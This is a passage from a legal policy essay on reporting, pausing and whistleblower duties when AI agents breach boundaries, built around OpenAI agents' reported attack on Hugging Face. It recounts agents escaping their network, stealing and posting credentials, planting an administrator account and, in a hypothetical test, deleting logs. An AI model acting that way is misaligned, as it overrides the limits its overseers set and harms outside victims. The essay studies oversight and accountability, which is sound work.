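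OpenAI's report says that a team "observed" disallowed internet access in late May, while The Next Web says that the company "knew". The difference matters because someone can observe an agent on a website and find out only later that its run was supposed to be offline. The report calls the access "disallowed", but it was written three months later by people who knew what had happened next, so the word may not reflect what the team understood in May. The team would have had good grounds to suspect harm to outsiders if it also saw the agents that were using strangers' credentials on Hugging Face that day, but perhaps not if it saw only one agent reading a public page.

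By 27 June, the responders knew agents were using an internal service to move through the network. That probably counts as knowledge under the boundary trigger, unless they thought the test allowed it. Wilful blindness doesn't apply, because they investigated the alert. Recklessness depends on whether they recognised a real chance of a break-in elsewhere when they advised against stopping.

In early July, the responders almost certainly knew what the agents had done. They found a hidden administrator account and tools for running commands, which OpenAI's report treats as signs of a full takeover. A duty to report unauthorised access would clearly have applied. Liability for failing to stop the agents is less clear, because the responders may honestly have believed that their fixes had ended the danger. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed,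 which could mean either that the fix was working or that agents were still trying to get out. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone noticed the attempts at the time.

The word "unknown" appears in the table because nobody outside OpenAI has seen what its staff were thinking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report includes almost none of its employees' reasoning. A prosecutor's case would depend on that reasoning.

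More evidence may come from California, which sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The state alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack (YAC News, 2026, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Missing a warning is closer to negligence than to knowledge, but the incidents in testing, if proven, could support either side. Staff who had seen agents escape dozens of times had more reason to expect another escape, but if the earlier escapes did no harm, they also had more reason to think this one would do none.

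The three decisions may not be the most important ones. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators who focus on how the models behaved, rather than how managers designed the tests, risk helping the company defend itself. Their point also applies to an offence that depends only on what the on-call staff saw. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. If managers knew that they were giving persistent agents impossible tasks with the safeguards off, they may have understood the danger better than the person who read the alert. An offence triggered when an agent crosses a boundary would miss that knowledge, because the managers would have had it beforehand.

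## Choosing what the person must do and what protects them

An engineer who knows that an AI agent has crossed a boundary also needs to know what the law requires her to do. The easiest duty to justify is telling one named person at her company, because the company is better placed to inform the government and warn the victim. A duty to pause the agent would prevent more harm, but it is fair only to people who have the authority and a safe way to do so. None of these duties will work well if the engineer can lose her job for reporting or if her report can help convict her, and current law gives her only patchy protection against either.

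### Five possible duties

| Duty | What it achieves | What can go wrong | Who should owe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a superior | Brings in someone with more authority within minutes | The superior does nothing | Anyone assigned to run or watch the agent |
| Tell a regulator | Lets the government spot patterns and warn other companies | The report arrives too late to stop the agent | The company, through a named officer |
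| Warn the victim | Lets the victim change passwords and close the gap | The engineer doesn't know who the victim is, or gets the facts wrong | The company |
| Pause the agent | Stops the harm and keeps the evidence | Services that depend on the agent stop too | People with the authority, the access and a tested procedure |
| Shut the agent down | Stops the harm if a pause doesn't work | Work and evidence may disappear | Senior staff, or on-call staff when a pause fails |

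Warning the victim could do more good than telling a superior or a regulator, because only the victim can change its own passwords. But the warning has to arrive quickly, and a report due in 72 hours would not have helped Hugging Face on 11 July. According to OpenAI, its agents first got internal settings out of a Hugging Face server at 4.38 that day, and by 5.04 they had posted working credentials for Hugging Face's systems on their message board.

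The warning should still come from the engineer's company rather than from her. She may see only a server's address and not know whose it is. If she misreads an alert and tells another company that her employer has hacked it, she could cause a panic and a lawsuit. Her company can check the facts and should have to warn the victim as soon as it knows whom to call.

A statute that only required people to "stop" an agent might encourage them to destroy evidence, because a shutdown ends the run and may erase the agent's memory and logs. A pause suspends the agent and keeps both. Milder options include cutting the agent's network connection or cancelling its passwords. When OpenAI's responders took the compromised software service offline on 5 July, they preserved its storage.

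### When stopping an agent is dangerous

Suppose a hospital's agent assigns beds and sends drug orders to the pharmacy, and the engineer discovers that it is also copying patients' records to an outside server. If she shuts it down, the copying stops, but so do the drug orders, and the nurses may not notice straight away. It would be safer to block the outside connection and let the agent keep running under supervision until staff can take over. Stopping a payment agent halfway through a batch may leave money taken from some accounts but not delivered, and restarting it may pay some people twice.

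Pausing makes sense when the chance that the alert is genuine, multiplied by the damage a pause would prevent, is greater than the harm the pause would do. Suppose, for illustration, that a real escape would do $1 million of damage. If pausing a research run wastes $2,000 of computing time, the engineer should pause it whenever the chance of a real escape is above 0.2%. If pausing a payment system would do $600,000 of damage, she should wait until the chance is above 60%.

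Nobody can do these sums reliably in the middle of the night, so companies should do them in advance for each system and give on-call staff a written procedure. A company that has never worked out how to stop its hospital agent safely is more to blame than the employee who hesitates.

Someone with the authority to stop an agent may not have the ability, and vice versa. A system administrator may have the permissions to stop the hospital's agent without knowing which wards depend on it, while a senior nurse may know that and have the authority to decide, but have no access to the controls. A duty to stop should apply only to someone who has both authority and ability. To avoid punishing that person whichever choice they make, the law should excuse them if they honestly believe that stopping the agent would do more harm, and protect them from being sued or sacked if they pause it in good faith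 and the alert turns out to be false.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The rules OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face break-in are a useful benchmark. OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and whoever answers can end the experiment. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

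Under this rule, the engineer who read her alert at 2.04 would have until 2.34 to disprove it or pause the run. The rule would probably have changed the decision on 27 June too, because the responders had traced the alert to real activity and could hardly have called it false. It might have led OpenAI to stop the runs sooner on 19 July. But responders can only pause an agent they have identified, and OpenAI is still building tools to find and halt runs by type of agent or task.

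The rule's main strength is that doubt leads to a pause. But it covers research, where a pause does little harm, so it would be a poor rule for a hospital. It can also allow an hour between detection and a pause, more than twice as long as the agents needed on 11 July, and it depends on somebody answering the page. OpenAI is working on a system that would end evaluations automatically if nobody responds quickly, which would deal with an engineer who ignores a page much better than a prosecution would.

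OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Specifying who can approve a restart matters because OpenAI has never said who approved the one on 7 July. A regulator could require every large developer to name these people in advance.

The 30-minute limit is too strict for a criminal law to enforce, but it could work as a defence. If a legislature created a failure-to-stop offence, someone who paused a research run within 30 minutes, or followed an approved procedure for a live system, would know she was safe from conviction.

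### Reporting something you helped to cause

The engineer may have started the run herself, or switched off the safeguard that would have contained it. A law requiring her to report the escape could then force her to give evidence against herself, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. Two Supreme Court cases about compulsory reports suggest how courts would handle this.

In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the defendant had failed to register as a professional gambler and pay a $50 tax. Nearly every form of gambling was illegal in his state, and tax offices gave prosecutors lists of everyone who had registered. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defence. It rejected the argument that he could have avoided incriminating himself by giving up gambling, because the privilege protects guilty people as well as innocent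 ones.

In *California v. Byers* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result. California required drivers involved in an accident to stop and give their name and address. Byers had caused an accident by overtaking illegally and was accused of leaving without doing so. Five of the nine justices found no conflict with the privilege. Four of them reasoned that the law applied to every driver, that driving is legal, and that most accidents don't involve a crime. The fifth, Justice Harlan, accepted that the risk of self-incrimination was real. He upheld the law because the state needed the information for a purpose other than prosecution and asked drivers for very little.

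A duty to report AI agents falls between the two. Running an agent is lawful, like driving, and most escapes probably aren't crimes under current law. But the duty would apply to a small group of people, and a useful report has to describe what happened. Courts would probably uphold the duty in general, though an engineer who had disabled a safeguard might still have a good defence in her own case. Her defence would be stronger if Congress passed the Hawley–Murphy bill, because her report could then be evidence of a new crime. A reporting duty becomes more like the one in *Marchetti* as legislatures create more offences involving AI agents.

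A duty to pause an agent is less of a problem. The four justices in *Byers* thought that stopping a car is not testimony, and the same is presumably true of stopping an agent. But Harlan thought that stopping and identifying oneself couldn't be separated.

### Why companies can't refuse to report

Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a man who controlled two small companies, with his wife and mother as officers in name only. It held, five to four, that he had to hand over the companies' records even if doing so incriminated him, because he held them on the companies' behalf. If he had run the business in his own name, he could have claimed the privilege.

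The Ninth Circuit confirmed in *In re Twelve Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2018) that the rule applies to companies of any size. When the Justice Department (2019) opposed a further appeal in that case, it quoted the trial judge's view that the rule also covers limited liability companies. Appeals courts disagree about whether it covers people who have left the company, according to *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine* (2025).

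A legislature can therefore require the company to file the report and let it pick a writer who had nothing to do with the escape. The engineer only has to tell the responsible officer. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because her message to the officer becomes a company record, which prosecutors can demand.

The best solution is use immunity, which prevents prosecutors from using a person's report, or anything they find because of it, to convict her. They can still charge her if they prove that their evidence came from somewhere else. In *Marchetti*, the government asked the Court to add a similar protection to the gambling law. The Court found the idea attractive but left it to Congress, so a drafter shouldn't count on judges to add immunity to a statute that lacks it.

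The chemical spills law in the U.S. Code already gives this protection to people who report a release. It is a good model for an AI law, with two changes. Its immunity covers notifications to the government, and an AI law should also cover the engineer's message to her own company. An AI law should also make companies preserve their logs automatically. If investigators looked for the log of her alert only because she had reported it, a court might not let prosecutors use the log against her. If the company had to hand over the log anyway, prosecutors could show that they didn't get it through her report.

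The AI Incident Reporting Act protects the wrong party. It protects the developer, which has no privilege against self-incrimination, but does not clearly protect the engineer, who has that privilege.

### Whistleblowers

Immunity from prosecution won't stop the engineer's employer from firing her for reporting. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for speaking up. An employee who shows that her report contributed to her dismissal will win unless the company has clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with their directors every quarter, excluding any director whom a report accuses.

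These protections are strong, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The on-call engineer probably qualifies, but a colleague on another team may not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The employee must also reasonably believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sees an agent copy another company's passwords would rarely meet that test.

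SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues. The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though the same law directs incident reports there. An employee who contacted the Office would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that such a failure had occurred, and could report it to regulators, the police, Congress or their own superiors. Anyone fired for reporting could get their job back,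 with double their lost pay.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who had warned the government about the risk before the Hugging Face break-in. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. The bill would give her a much better claim, though her employer could still dispute whether the danger was substantial and specific.

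Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists it as still in committee. In June 2026, Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the full House with one from a Senate committee, so the full Senate had probably not voted on the amendment by then.

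Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects an employee who warns the victim directly, which is another reason to give the duty to warn victims to the company. A new law should protect every report it requires, whatever the size of the danger, because it would be wrong to let an employer fire an engineer for a report she was required to make under threat of prison.

### Confidentiality agreements and lawyers

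Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2024 OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Grassley's office argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter people from coming forward. His bill would prevent employees from signing away its protections, and SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. A criminal duty to report needs a similar clause that also covers contractors and outside evaluators.

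Attorney-client privilege protects what a company's staff tell its lawyers to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so a company can't make an agent's log secret by emailing it to a lawyer. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill deals with the privilege. An engineer would be wise to report what the agent did and when, and leave out what the lawyers thought about it.

The law should also say that telling the legal department doesn't count as telling the responsible officer. Otherwise, a company could send all its bad news to lawyers, who can claim that their conversations are confidential. Lawyers should probably be exempt if they learn about an incident only while giving advice, since staff would stop asking for advice if lawyers had to report what they heard. British money-laundering law has a similar exemption. An exemption for AI incidents shouldn't protect a lawyer who helps to hide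 one.

### Late reports and sealed tests

If the engineer goes back to bed and changes her mind at six, use immunity stops prosecutors from using her report to convict her, but she may still worry that they'll use the log. A safe harbour would give her a better reason to come forward. If she reported late but before anyone else discovered the escape, she could face a civil penalty instead of prosecution. The penalty should rise with the delay, because otherwise people might treat the later deadline as the real one. Like the protection pilots get for reporting accidental violations, the safe harbour should exclude deliberate wrongdoing, such as deleting records or telling the agent to carry on.

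Sealed tests need a different kind of safe harbour. Researchers often try to provoke misbehaviour to study it, and a law that made them report it every time they succeeded would discourage useful work. But an exemption for all testing, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would be far too broad.

A better exemption would depend on which systems the agent touched. Before the test, the researchers would list the machines reserved for it, with a reliable date so that nobody could write the list afterwards. Anything that happened on those machines would be exempt. The exemption would end as soon as the agent reached anything else, including a server that the rest of the company used. Under this rule, OpenAI's exemption would have ended by 26 June, when agents under test took control of a software service shared across its research network.

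### A sample offence

A drafter could combine these choices as follows:

> (1) A person whom a covered company assigns to run or oversee an AI agent commits an offence if they know that the agent has escaped its permitted network, or entered someone else's computer or account without permission, and wilfully fail to report it in time. They must tell the responsible officer within an hour or, if they are that officer, the regulator within 72 hours. (2) Anyone who destroys a record to hide such an event, or orders someone else to do so, commits an offence. (3) Subsection (1) does not cover events confined to systems reserved for a test in a plan written beforehand. (4) Prosecutors may not use a report, or evidence it leads to, against the individual who made it, except to prove that they lied.

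Each part has an alternative that would change who is guilty or what they have to do.

| Choice in the sample | Main alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned by a covered company | Anyone who knows | Customers and small businesses could face prosecution |
| Knowledge that the agent crossed a boundary | Reasonable grounds to suspect it | People who misread an alert could be guilty, and staff would report far more false alarms |
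| "Wilfully" | Knowledge of the facts alone | Not having heard of the duty would usually be no defence |
| Telling the officer | Telling the officer and pausing the agent, if authorised and able to do so safely | The law would prevent more harm, but juries would have to second-guess difficult decisions |
| One hour | "As soon as practicable" | The deadline would suit more situations but be less certain |
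| Destroying records | Any attempt to prevent a report | A manager who ordered silence but left the records alone would be guilty too |
| An exemption for reserved systems | An exemption for all structured testing | The Hugging Face attack might be exempt |
| Immunity for the report and the evidence it leads to | Immunity for the report alone | Prosecutions would be easier, but the law would be more open to a Fifth Amendment challenge |

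### Three cases

A man runs an online bicycle shop and uses an agent to buy stock. The agent starts ordering parts on credit in the names of companies that don't exist. Two suppliers complain, and he ignores them because the parts keep arriving. He is not guilty under the sample offence. His shop isn't a covered company, and the agent hasn't broken into anything if it used the suppliers' ordinary order forms. Existing laws on fraud or stolen property may well cover his conduct, though, because he is keeping goods that he knows the agent obtained by deception.

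The new offence would reach him only if it covered small businesses and used a trigger based on harm. It would then require him to report a fraud he was profiting from, which is uncomfortably close to *Marchetti*. If he runs the shop in his own name, he has the privilege against self-incrimination. If he has set up a company, he has to hand over its records, though the government still couldn't make him incriminate himself in oral testimony without giving him immunity.

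In the second case, a researcher builds a fake corporate network and gives an agent an impossible deadline to see whether it will cheat. The agent breaks into a part of the network she told it to avoid, copies some fake passwords and deletes the log. She watches for three hours and does nothing. She is not guilty, because everything happened on machines her plan had reserved for the test.

If the agent reaches the real internet and she realises it, however, she must tell the responsible officer within an hour. If she mistakes a real website for part of the simulation, she is still not guilty, because she doesn't know that the agent has escaped. Anthropic's staff were in a similar position when they believed that their test machines were offline.

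In the third case, the on-call engineer messages her manager at 2.20 to say that an agent is inside another company's server. He tells her to delete the alert before the morning shift sees it. He is guilty under subsection (2) even if she refuses, provided the prosecution proves he was trying to hide the break-in. He would have a defence if he honestly thought the alert was false and only meant to clear it away. Current law might not cover him unless he was trying to obstruct a federal investigation.

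The engineer hasn't yet done her duty, because her manager isn't the responsible officer. She has until 3.04 to tell that officer. If she deletes the alert to hide the break-in, she is guilty as well, and her manager's order is no excuse. If she refuses to delete it, tells the officer and loses her job, SB 53 may not protect her, because a few stolen passwords fall far short of a catastrophe.
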